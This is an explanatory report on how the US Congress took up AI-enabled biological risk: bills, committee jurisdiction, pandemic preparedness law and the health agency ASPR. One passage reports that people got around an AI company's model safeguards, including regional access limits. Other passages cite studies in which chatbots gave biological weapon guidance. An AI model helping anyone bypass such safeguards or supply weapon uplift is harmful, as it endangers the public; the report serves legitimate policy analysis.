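# How the US Congress took up AI-enabled biological risk: bills, pandemic preparedness and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, 2022–2026

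## How Congress divides responsibility for biological threats and for AI

Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced bills out of concern that artificial intelligence (AI) will make biological weapons easier to design or obtain. Some would have the federal health department study the danger. Others would require tests of the most capable AI models, or require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their orders and customers. Over the same years, Congress tried to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 (PAHPA), the basic law on federal health emergency programs. It also received proposals from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body it had created in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022. Congress had enacted no broad regulatory powers over AI, in biology or elsewhere, when the Congressional Research Service updated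 its briefing paper *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* on November 16, 2026.

AI-bio convergence is the field's term for the growing use of AI in biology, for research and potentially for harm. It touches two older fields, biodefense and biosecurity. Biodefense is government work to prevent, detect and respond to biological attacks and outbreaks. Biosecurity covers the measures that keep dangerous biological materials, knowledge and tools out of the wrong hands. Congress already had separate committees for epidemics and technology, so in 2023 it was unclear which would take up a danger that belongs to both. The choice matters because a health committee mostly works through preparedness programs and the agencies that run them, while a commerce committee works through standards and duties on companies.

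### Two routes from AI to biological harm

One possible source of risk is frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models and which most people use as chatbots. Such a model might give someone with little training advice that would otherwise require a teacher or years of laboratory work, such as why an experiment failed. Researchers call this gain in knowledge or skill "uplift".

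The other route is through biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data that predict or design proteins, genes or other biological structures. These tools are of little use to novices, who could not make or test the designs, but a trained biologist might use one to design a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on record. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, that current tools for screening DNA orders might not detect such sequences.

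The two routes call for different remedies. Uplift from chatbots can be addressed by testing models before release, which involves the handful of companies that build frontier models. For novel designs, the remedy lies with the companies that turn digital sequences into physical DNA. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and J. Michael McQuade, lists AI uplift and AI-enabled design as separate drivers of risk, alongside cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. It calls for binding rules that require biosecurity evaluations of advanced models before deployment and screening of DNA orders and customers.

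How far either route is open in practice is still disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that individuals had got around safeguards in its models, including safeguards against access from certain regions. CRS adds that these people were working scientists and that Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm. The episode therefore gives Congress some evidence about how well safeguards work but very little about who would use a model to make a weapon. CRS also notes that someone must synthesize and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works, and that many designs may not be viable.

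The sceptics Glenn Cross and Seth Carus accepted in October 2025 that AI can lower some barriers, but argued that the largest practical bottlenecks are real-world testing and delivery, which no chatbot removes. *Biosecurity 2026*, an annotated bibliography from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), summarizes their argument alongside a count by Derrick Tin and two co-authors of every recorded bioterrorist attack from 1970 to 2019. The 33 attacks made up 0.02 percent of all known terrorist attacks and caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries. Tin's group also warned that some attacks probably went unreported and that biological weapons can cause more casualties than conventional ones. The figures end before capable chatbots existed, so they show how rarely people attempted such attacks or succeeded without AI, and are only a starting point for estimating the risk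 with it.

The sceptics also disagree with those more worried about the risk over who poses the threat. Cross and Carus focus on a few capable, motivated states. Cross, with Al Mauroni, had argued a few months earlier that biotechnology and AI could give China more tailored options in a regional war. A threat from states falls naturally to the armed services committees, while almost any committee could take up the threat of untrained individuals using a chatbot.

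### The standing committees

Most bills begin and end in a standing committee, a permanent panel of members with authority over defined subjects. Four fields matter here.

| Field | Senate committee | House committee | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health preparedness | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) | Energy and Commerce | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Defense | Armed Services | Armed Services | Department of Defense |
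| Homeland security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security | Department of Homeland Security |
| Technology and standards | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology; in part Energy and Commerce | NIST, National Science Foundation, Federal Trade Commission |

HELP and Energy and Commerce have traditionally handled civilian biodefense, including PAHPA and the health department office that runs much of the work under it, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). Energy and Commerce has a far wider reach than HELP. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), a guide for congressional staff from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, says it has the broadest jurisdiction of any authorizing committee, covering the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission as well as health.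 For the committee's work on AI, the guide's May 2026 edition lists only hearings on energy demand and on health care. The same edition has no entry for HELP, which suggests that people who lobby on AI did not then count the Senate's main biodefense committee among their targets.

The armed services committees write the annual defense authorization act. The House committee's version for fiscal 2025 included a pilot program for AI-powered biotechnology in national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. A House Homeland Security subcommittee on emergency management and technology deals with weapons of mass destruction and health security threats. Its work is therefore close to the subject of AI and biological weapons, but its authority is mainly over the Department of Homeland Security.

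Senate Commerce and House Science share oversight of NIST, so bills on how to test and measure AI usually went to them. In one session in June 2026, House Science approved ten AI bills, on subjects from consumer deception to data center energy use, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. One of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give a basis in law to CAISI, the Commerce Department center that evaluates AI models. Babin supported more money for the center in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*.

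### Groups formed around AI

No standing committee in either chamber deals only with AI. Two House subcommittees have AI in their names. The one under Judiciary also covers courts and intellectual property, and the one under Financial Services also covers digital assets and financial technology. Neither is an obvious place to handle biological weapons. Since 2023, Congress has instead set up a series of temporary and informal bodies on AI.

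The Senate's effort came first. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and three colleagues, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, held a series of meetings with invited experts, called AI Insight Forums. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, lists nine, on subjects such as the workforce, elections and copyright. None had biology as its theme. The last two, on safeguarding against AI risks and on national security, came closest, and Mowshowitz objected that the gravest dangers got only part of those two sessions. After the forums, the organizers told reporters that committees would hold hearings on potential bills, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call it a consequential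 mistake to have done so much of the work behind closed doors. Schumer's office published participants' statements, including those in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but the discussions were off the record, so no transcript shows how much the senators heard about biological risk.

Schumer presented the Senate AI Working Group's conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a document that Connecticut Public's *A bipartisan group of senators unveils a plan to tackle artificial intelligence* (2024) described as a road map. The group asked for at least $32 billion a year in non-defense spending on AI innovation and addressed its requests to the Appropriations Committee and "the relevant committees of jurisdiction". The four senators could not report a bill to the floor themselves and left that work to the existing committees.

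The House followed in February 2024 with a bipartisan task force of 24 members, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The task force published its final report that December. A year later, the Democrats set up the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Task force veterans received key roles in it, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone became co-chairs because they were the senior Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce. Each chamber also has an AI caucus, a voluntary group of members with no legislative powers, and both caucuses predate 2023.

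By the autumn of 2026 several senators wanted something stronger, a select committee created solely to deal with AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for one to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties for one with subpoena power and a duty to draft legislative recommendations. His list of topics, in the release *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, includes workers, children, elections and energy but not biology. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, in a letter of November 19, grouped "cyber and biorisk" together as national security problems and suggested a select committee that would complement the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

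The letter went to the two candidates for majority leader, since Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland answered with a plan for a joint committee of the House and Senate, arguing that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority*). *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, makes a similar proposal. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer was working with incoming committee chairs and members across the caucus, which suggests that he would rely on the standing committees. Schumer won the contest, and the Senate had created no AI committee by December 3, when he named his leadership team (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic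 leadership team*).

### How a bill reaches a committee, and how it lapses

When a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker formally refers it to one or more committees, but the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the daily decisions. The main guide is Rule X, which lists each committee's policy subjects. These subjects are broad, so two or more committees often have a claim to the same bill. The Speaker then names a primary committee and may add others. Each receives the whole bill but acts only on the parts within its field. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* explains that precedent also guides referrals. One referral gives a committee jurisdiction over later measures of the same type, even if the original referral was a mistake, and amendments to an enacted law presumptively return to the committee that wrote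 it.

Under that last rule, a House bill that amends PAHPA will ordinarily go to Energy and Commerce, even if much of it concerns AI. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* describes the referral system as an intricate series of precedents and informal agreements on top of a House rule that still has gaps and overlaps. A new subject such as AI falls into a gap at first, and early referrals then help determine which committees handle it.

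The Senate usually sends a bill to the one committee whose subject predominates in the text. Its rules allow referral to several committees, but senators seldom use this option, according to ProQuest's *Refer a bill to one or more committees*. The House can avoid choosing a single committee by referring a bill to several.

Committee chairs decide which bills to take up, and they leave most alone. Committees rarely formally reject the bills they disapprove of; in the words of THOMAS, the Library of Congress's old legislative website, these bills "die" in committee. Committees may hold hearings on a wider range of subjects than they can legislate on, and their jurisdictions overlap more often in oversight than in reporting bills. A hearing on AI and pathogens therefore shows that a committee is interested in the subject, but not that it could report a bill on it.

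A bill stalled in committee can still pass as part of a larger one. Senators may offer its text as a floor amendment, and the Congressional Research Service (2008) notes that no general rule requires the amendment to be relevant to the measure under debate. The defense authorization act is the preferred bill for this because Congress passes it every year. The BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal purchases from biotechnology companies that the government designates as a concern, became law in December 2025 as part of the defense act for fiscal 2026. When a bill passes this way, its success reflects the larger bill and the leaders who control it more than the committee that first received it.

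Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end lapses. To continue, a sponsor must reintroduce it under a new number and with a new referral. The 119th Congress opened in January 2025 and ends on January 3, 2027, when the 120th begins and Democrats take control of both chambers (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Bills still pending in early December 2026 had about four weeks left, and the chairs who had declined to advance them were about to lose their posts.

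### Policy venues and the rival explanations

Political scientists use the term "policy venues" for the places where an issue can get an authoritative decision. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the idea in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), arguing that an issue's venue and its public image shape each other. For years a single congressional committee dominated civilian nuclear power, while most people saw the technology as a source of progress. As critics recast it as a danger to safety and the environment, other committees, regulators and courts took an interest, and the committee's dominance ended. Advocates who lose in one venue have a reason to look for another and to describe their issue in terms that fit it.

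Congress can treat the convergence of AI and biology in at least three ways: as an outbreak to prepare for, a technology to test, or a contest with China. Each suits a different part of Congress. The history of the bills since 2023 supports one of three explanations, or a mix of them.

If Congress handled the issue through its old biodefense channels, the bills should have gone mainly to HELP and Energy and Commerce and put ASPR or another health agency in charge. Their sponsors should have had a record on epidemics and bioterrorism, and their supporters should have been public health and biodefense groups. If Congress used new AI channels, the sponsors should have come from the working group, the task force or the AI caucuses, the supporters should have been AI companies and AI safety organizations, and the work should have gone to NIST or CAISI. The remaining explanation is that Congress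 used general channels, and measures advanced because the armed services committees or party leaders had a bill moving. In that case, neither the biodefense nor the AI constituency mattered much.

Senate Commerce and House Science are hard to classify as either general committees or AI channels. Both oversaw NIST long before the current wave of AI, so a bill on DNA standards could be referred to them without any help from people who care about AI. A referral to either supports the AI explanation only if the bill's sponsors or supporters came to the subject through AI.

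Four facts about each bill help distinguish the explanations: the committee of referral, the sponsors' committee seats and legislative record, the agency that would do the work, and the organizations that campaigned for the bill. All four point to an AI channel for the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, though they agree this clearly for few bills on biological risk. The act's sponsors were Maria Cantwell, who chaired Senate Commerce, and Todd Young, a member of the committee and one of the four hosts of the Insight Forums. The bill went to their own committee and would have written the AI Safety Institute at NIST, CAISI's predecessor, into law. More than 45 technology organizations wrote in support, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*.

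The facts are also less independent than they look. Whoever drafts a bill can influence which committee receives it by choosing the agency. A study of AI and pathogens would go to HELP if the bill assigned it to the assistant secretary in charge of ASPR, and to Commerce if the bill assigned it to NIST. In the House, the Speaker and Parliamentarian may also weigh the sponsor's committee assignment and acknowledged expertise, which the Congressional Research Service (2006) lists among the informal factors in referral. When a HELP member sponsors a health bill that goes to HELP, the match may therefore reflect one decision made in the senator's office before introduction, and it would be wrong to count it as two or three separate signs of a biodefense channel.

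Referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee is harder to interpret, because the committee handles both health and much of technology and commerce law. A House bill on AI-enabled pathogens would probably go there under either the biodefense or the AI explanation. The subcommittee is better evidence, since bills in the health subcommittee have followed a different path from those in the communications and technology subcommittee. However, the full committee's chair often has discretion over subcommittee referral and may keep a bill at the full committee. For House bills, the main evidence is therefore the agency and the organized supporters.

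## The Markey–Budd bills on AI and public health threats

On July 18, 2023, Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, announced two bills on the danger that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Both senators sat on the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. The bills assigned the work to the health department, and neither would have regulated AI companies. Markey led the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (S. 2399), which would have required the assistant secretary for preparedness and response to study the danger. Budd led the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats (S. 2346), which would have had the health secretary write a plan for dealing with it.

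### The assessment bill

The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (S. 2399), about a page long, would add one subsection to section 2811 of the Public Health Service Act, which creates the assistant secretary's post and lists its duties. The assistant secretary would have to "conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities" on whether advances in AI can help develop "novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons, or chemical weapons", intentionally or not. The bill's examples of such advances are open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It does not mention biological design tools, but the words "such as" before the examples mean that these tools could also be covered.

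It is unclear whether "novel" describes only the pathogens or everything in the list. If it describes everything, the study would not have covered help with a known virus such as smallpox, even though a chatbot trained on published literature is more likely to provide information about known viruses than to design new ones.

The new duty would have extended an existing one. The assistant secretary already helps maintain a current assessment of national security threats that could cause a public health emergency, under the "Threat awareness" paragraph in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The partners include the Director of National Intelligence, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the secretaries of defense and homeland security. The list also covers "other relevant Federal officials", so ASPR could have consulted NIST or the Energy Department,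 but the bill would not have required it to.

Congress might never have seen the results of the assessment. Under the bill, ASPR's activities "may include" putting a summary in the National Health Security Strategy, which the health secretary sends to Congress, so ASPR could have complied without reporting anything. The law firm Akin nonetheless wrote in *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) that ASPR would have to issue a report, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, an entry in a public database of AI policy documents, describes the summary as a requirement. Any summary might also have been delayed, because the secretary submits the strategy only every four years, counting from 2018, according to the U.S. Code's *National Health Security Strategy*. Had the bill become law in 2023, the next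 edition would have been due in 2026.

The bill sets no deadline for the first assessment, authorizes no money and does not define AI. It also gives ASPR no right to examine a company's models or see its test results.

Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced a House companion with the same operative text on July 18. The bill is H.R. 4704, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) links to its text and summary on Congress.gov under that number. Akin gave the number as H.R. 4702, which may come from the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a separate bill on DNA orders from the same week.

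Two more Democrats, David Trone and Dean Phillips, and another Republican, Marcus Molinaro, joined as sponsors. The House referred the bill to Energy and Commerce, which sent it to its health subcommittee on July 21, 2023. The subcommittee took no further action.

### The strategy bill

Budd's bill, the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (U.S. Senate, 2023), is longer and more demanding. It would give the health secretary 180 days from enactment to send Congress a strategy for addressing misuse of AI that threatens "national health security". The secretary would first consult AI experts and the developers of medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and other products for emergencies.

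The strategy would have to set out the department's duties and goals, with metrics for judging success. It would also identify gaps in public health capabilities and explain how to close them. It would have to cover the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment, and the secretary could add other risks. It would not have to cover chemical weapons, which Markey's assessment bill names. The strategy bill also deals only with misuse, while the assessment bill covers accidents too, through the words "intentionally or unintentionally".

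The bill names only two committees, HELP and Energy and Commerce, as recipients of the strategy. Other committees with jurisdiction would also receive it, in a form that protects national security. The secretary would have to produce the strategy once and would not have to update it.

Budd's bill would also amend section 2811, under which the assistant secretary already directs policy on federal responses to public health emergencies, including those that arise from cyberattacks. The amendment would add responses under the new AI strategy directly after the reference to cyberattacks. Like Markey's bill, Budd's provides no money and places no duty on AI companies, which would take part only as stakeholders whom the secretary chose to consult.

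The two bills do not fit together well. If both had passed at once, the strategy would have been due within six months, but the assessment it should have been based on had no deadline.

### Reasons, warnings and supporters

In his July 2023 announcement, Senator Edward J. Markey (2023) argued that the government had fallen behind on emerging technologies before and should not repeat the mistake. Budd said he did not want it to be "caught flat-footed". Both senators mentioned growing warnings that AI could let people with limited technical knowledge design weapons, but they named no study. In a statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *Reps Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*, Eshoo warned that AI could be used to design lethal new agents or to resurrect the worst pathogens in history. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, she had urged the White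 House science office to address biosecurity risks from AI.

Budd's office gave more specific evidence when he and Markey reintroduced the strategy bill in February 2025. Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025) cites two studies and a news report:

- In a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, researchers found that AI could quickly design new and highly toxic compounds. Budd's office dates it to 2019, but it appeared in 2022. It concerns chemical weapons, which the strategy bill does not require the secretary to cover.
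- Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that chatbots could help people without laboratory training develop viruses with pandemic potential, in the office's summary. The students collected advice from chatbots in a classroom exercise and made no virus, so the study is evidence about access to information and says little about whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work.
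- The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the Chinese app DeepSeek could "provide instructions for a bioweapon attack". This was the most recent of the three warnings and the closest to the bill's subject, but the existence of instructions does not show that they would work.

Together, these are good reason to investigate, which is all that either bill proposed. They are much weaker evidence that AI had already made it possible for a novice to build a biological weapon.

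Four organizations, none of them an AI company, endorsed the assessment bill in 2023. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative work on biosecurity, while the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Progress have wider interests in science policy. Alec Stapp, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, praised the bill for making the country more resilient to engineered, accidental and natural biological threats, without mentioning AI.

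These supporters, the health agency, the sponsors' seats on HELP and the referrals to health panels all fit the biodefense explanation. But Markey's interest in AI was broader. A month earlier, he and Senator Gary Peters of Michigan had asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to study the harms of generative AI. Markey may have chosen the health department simply because it was the agency a HELP member could most easily direct.

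### What happened to the bills

The Senate referred S. 2399 to HELP on July 19, 2023, the last action in the bill's official record, according to CongressDocket's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). Both bills lapsed with the 118th Congress in January 2025.

Budd and Markey announced the strategy bill again on February 11, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025) is numbered S. 501 and dated February 10. Its provisions are the same as in 2023, and it was again referred to HELP. The referral was still its latest action in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page of the same title (2025). LegiPlex's tracking page, also of that title (2025), lists no House companion.

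The assessment bill does not seem to have been reintroduced. The senators' 2025 announcement covers only the strategy bill, and AGORA lists the assessment bill as defunct. The sponsors gave no reason for dropping it, but all the House sponsors except Crenshaw had left the chamber by January 2025. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed examples of AI-biology bills and included neither Markey–Budd bill. It chose newer ones that rely on NIST or on the government's next biodefense threat assessment. S. 501 will lapse with the current Congress unless it becomes law first. Its text had a better chance inside the PAHPA renewal, which the same committees were negotiating.

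### Whether ASPR was the right agency

Congress had practical reasons to start with an assessment in 2023. The evidence was thin, a study would have put no burden on companies while Congress decided whether rules were necessary, and a Democrat and a Republican could agree on it. ASPR was a reasonable choice for the task because it works with intelligence officials on threats. It also develops and stockpiles the drugs and vaccines that the government would need after an attack, so its findings could have influenced what the government bought.

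Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins center, made a similar case on November 8, 2023, to a HELP subcommittee that Markey chaired. The hearing was about AI in health care, but in *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* Inglesby used much of his testimony to press for action on pandemic risks. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI that called for several studies of biological risk. Inglesby objected that agencies did not have to send the studies to Congress and that the order did not clearly give priority to the worst outcomes. He asked Congress to commission a rapid report on whether the order went far enough. He argued that it would be "logical" to assign the report to ASPR because it already had responsibilities for DNA synthesis screening and for assessing research on enhanced pathogens.

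His testimony also contains the best argument against relying on ASPR alone. He treated testing AI models as a separate job and asked Congress to give it to "an agency", without naming one. He doubted that any agency had the authority to make developers open their models to government auditors. Biden's order had also placed most of the technical work outside ASPR. NIST was to write testing guidelines, the Energy Department was to build tools for evaluating models, and companies were to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department.

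A serious problem with the assessment bill is that it gave ASPR no right to test chatbots or see developers' own results. ASPR would have needed one or the other, preferably tests without safeguards, to learn whether a chatbot gives a novice real help. Instead, it would have depended on published research and companies' goodwill. A later Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a right of access. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

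ASPR's plans give little sign that it has since built the missing expertise. Its strategic plan for fiscal 2026 to 2029 includes regular assessment of emerging threats, but treats AI as a tool for improving those assessments and patient care. The executive summary of ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) mentions AI only in connection with emPOWER, a program that uses health data to find people at risk in disasters. These documents are weak evidence of what ASPR could do, since Congress never gave it the assignment.

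The agency's resources are a more serious concern. The administration requested $3.34 billion for fiscal 2027, about $356 million less than the year before. The request drops a $10 million allocation for "Disease X", a placeholder for an unidentified pathogen. An AI-designed virus would come close to fitting that description. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. planned to fold ASPR into the CDC, and one former official told NOTUS, in *A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response*, that the country would "get left in the dust" on disaster preparedness. ASPR still submitted its own budget in 2026.

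Sean Kaufman, the nominee to lead ASPR, told the HELP Committee in July that AI and biotechnology were shaping newer threats (Kaufman 2026, *Opening Statement*). Renewing PAHPA was the first of his five priorities, which did not include studying AI. The committee approved his nomination over the opposition of all its Democrats, according to CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward*.

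In December 2025 Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity specialist at the same Johns Hopkins center, advised a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee to let a different agency, CAISI, define the narrow set of biological AI models that pose risks to society. Pannu (2025) also wanted Congress to give CAISI the resources to do this. Markey and Budd could not have chosen CAISI in July 2023, because the government did not set up its predecessor until that autumn.

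The lack of model access matters much less for the strategy bill. A health secretary can plan for a treatment-resistant bacterium, and find the gaps in hospitals and stockpiles, without knowing which model might help someone design the bacterium. Testers at CAISI or the Energy Department would be better placed to judge the models and could pass their findings to ASPR, but neither Markey–Budd bill provided for that exchange.

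## Pandemic preparedness reauthorization, 2023 to 2026

Many of PAHPA's programs were due to expire on September 30, 2023, about ten weeks after Senators Markey and Budd announced their bills. Members and lobbyists usually try to add related ideas when a law comes up for renewal, so the PAHPA renewal was the obvious place for the Markey–Budd proposals. Congress failed to renew the law that year and again in December 2024. A new attempt began in 2026 and produced a bill on November 24.

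### What PAHPA authorizes

The 2006 act made the health department responsible for the medical side of the federal response to emergencies. It also renewed and renamed the post of the assistant secretary who heads ASPR. ASPR and the CDC run most of the programs under the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). The main ones are:

- The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office within ASPR, supports the late stages of developing medical countermeasures, as well as their manufacture and purchase.
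- The Strategic National Stockpile, which dates from 1999, holds vaccines, antidotes and other emergency supplies. For some products it may be the only source, as ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) explains.
- ASPR's Hospital Preparedness Program gives money to health departments in every state to help hospitals and other providers plan for disasters.
- The CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness program gives similar grants for the health departments' own emergency work.

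PAHPA grew out of several emergencies. On September 11, 2001, some federal medical teams had no clear instructions about where to go and waited at staging areas, according to ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026). Congress passed a bioterrorism law in 2002 and Project BioShield, which funds purchases of countermeasures, in 2004. After Hurricane Katrina exposed further weaknesses, PAHPA brought many of these reforms together. Fear of an avian influenza pandemic in 2005 also contributed, because reviews found state and local health departments unprepared to detect an outbreak quickly.

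Each renewal then added lessons from the latest emergency. The H1N1 influenza pandemic had mainly affected children, so the 2013 renewal dealt with their medical needs. The 2019 renewal followed Ebola and Zika and brought in several CDC programs on infectious disease. After COVID-19, Congress acted before PAHPA was due for renewal, passing the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022. The act created a White House office for pandemic policy and wrote some of the health department's new pandemic programs into law.

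Supporters of an AI provision had some reason for hope, since Congress had repeatedly expanded the law to cover new biological concerns. But most of those concerns came from emergencies that had already happened, and AI had not caused one. The avian flu scare is the best precedent for acting before a feared emergency happens.

PAHPA takes an "all-hazards" approach, covering emergencies whether "deliberate, accidental or natural", according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate HELP Committee seeks comments on pandemic and all-hazards preparedness*. That makes the law a suitable place to address a new biological danger, but it also gives the people who use it little reason to single one out, because a hospital needs much the same beds, masks and staff for a virus designed with AI as for one that came from an animal.

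### The AI study in the Senate bill

The 2023 renewal began with bipartisan requests for comments in both chambers. Richard Hudson, a North Carolina Republican, and Anna Eshoo, the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee, issued theirs on February 27, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Bernie Sanders, the independent chair of the Senate HELP Committee, and Bill Cassidy, its senior Republican, issued theirs on March 15. The committee took up its bill, S. 2333, in July and formally reported it in September.

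Section 407 of the bill, "Assessment of artificial intelligence threats to health security", is one of 49 sections in the Senate HELP Committee's section-by-section summary, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*. It would have had the health department commission a study of AI's potential dangers to health security from the National Academies, the private scientific bodies that advise the government. The study would also have covered roles, responsibilities and ways to reduce the risks, according to AGORA's *Pandemic Preparedness and Response Act, Sec. 407 ("AI Threats to Health Security")*.

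Section 407 probably grew out of the Markey–Budd assessment bill. The two texts cover nearly the same subject, and both senators sat on the committee that approved section 407 two months after they announced their bills at the latest. HELP's summary does not credit either of them, though, and the committee made several changes:

- The work went to outside scientists. The assessment bill had given it to the assistant secretary.
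- Congress would have received the results. AGORA describes an initial report and a later one on what the government had done in response, both from the National Academies. The assessment bill had left even a summary optional.
- The U.S. Senate text of the assessment bill put the new duty under the heading "Regular assessment of emerging risks". Section 407 called for a single study with a follow-up.

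The change in reporting was an improvement, because Congress could not use a study it never received to decide whether to legislate. But moving the work outside government would have left ASPR with no standing duty to monitor the problem as models improved, and a one-time study of chatbots would have become outdated quickly. Like the assessment bill, section 407 seems to have placed no duties on developers, and AGORA classifies it as applying mainly to the government.

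HELP did not adopt Budd's strategy bill as such. Section 201 of S. 2333 would have amended the assistant secretary's duties, which both Markey–Budd bills would also have changed. According to the committee's summary, it covers countermeasure requirements and supplies, including raw materials. Section 202 would have updated the National Health Security Strategy, adding material on medical readiness, the blood supply and natural disasters. Neither description mentions AI. A one-time study therefore replaced both a permanent assessment and a federal plan.

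HELP used studies for other difficult subjects too. In section 308, on prizes, the committee asked the National Academies to compare current ways of promoting drug development with alternatives. Prizes are one way to reward a company for a new drug without relying on high prices, which Sanders had campaigned against for years. In section 211, it asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the economic and health effects of COVID-19 policies. In each case, the committee could address a subject without first agreeing on what to do about it. Section 407 is therefore evidence of the committee's interest in AI, but not of much commitment.

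Other sections of the same title would have affected AI-enabled threats without naming AI. Section 401 would have clarified that the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, covers synthetic products and variants that work like a listed agent. A toxin redesigned with a biological design tool could have fallen under this rule even if its sequence looked unfamiliar. Section 403 would have sought advice from the government's biosecurity advisory board on how the program should respond to recent scientific advances.

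Section 405 would have updated federal guidance on screening DNA orders. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the section as a gene synthesis bill included in the package. HELP was thus willing to add several new biosecurity measures to PAHPA, including the AI study.

### The dispute over drug shortages

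In July 2023 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved two bills, H.R. 4420 for the CDC and H.R. 4421 for ASPR, mostly with the votes of its Republican majority. The committee's Democrats introduced their own bill, H.R. 4697, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). The Republican bills mostly renewed existing programs for four years and added some planning, oversight and reporting requirements.

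The main disagreement was over what the renewal should include. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had hoped it would broaden the agency's powers over drug supply. The trade publication Citeline reported, in *FDA – And Rx Supply Chain Resiliency – Strikeout In Senate's Draft Pandemic Prep Bill*, that the Senate HELP Committee's discussion draft contained none of the FDA's eight drug-related proposals. But the committee's later bill included a title on shortages. It would have required manufacturers to warn the FDA within 10 business days when a jump in demand or an export restriction was likely to leave them unable to supply a critical drug, and to identify the makers of their active ingredients.

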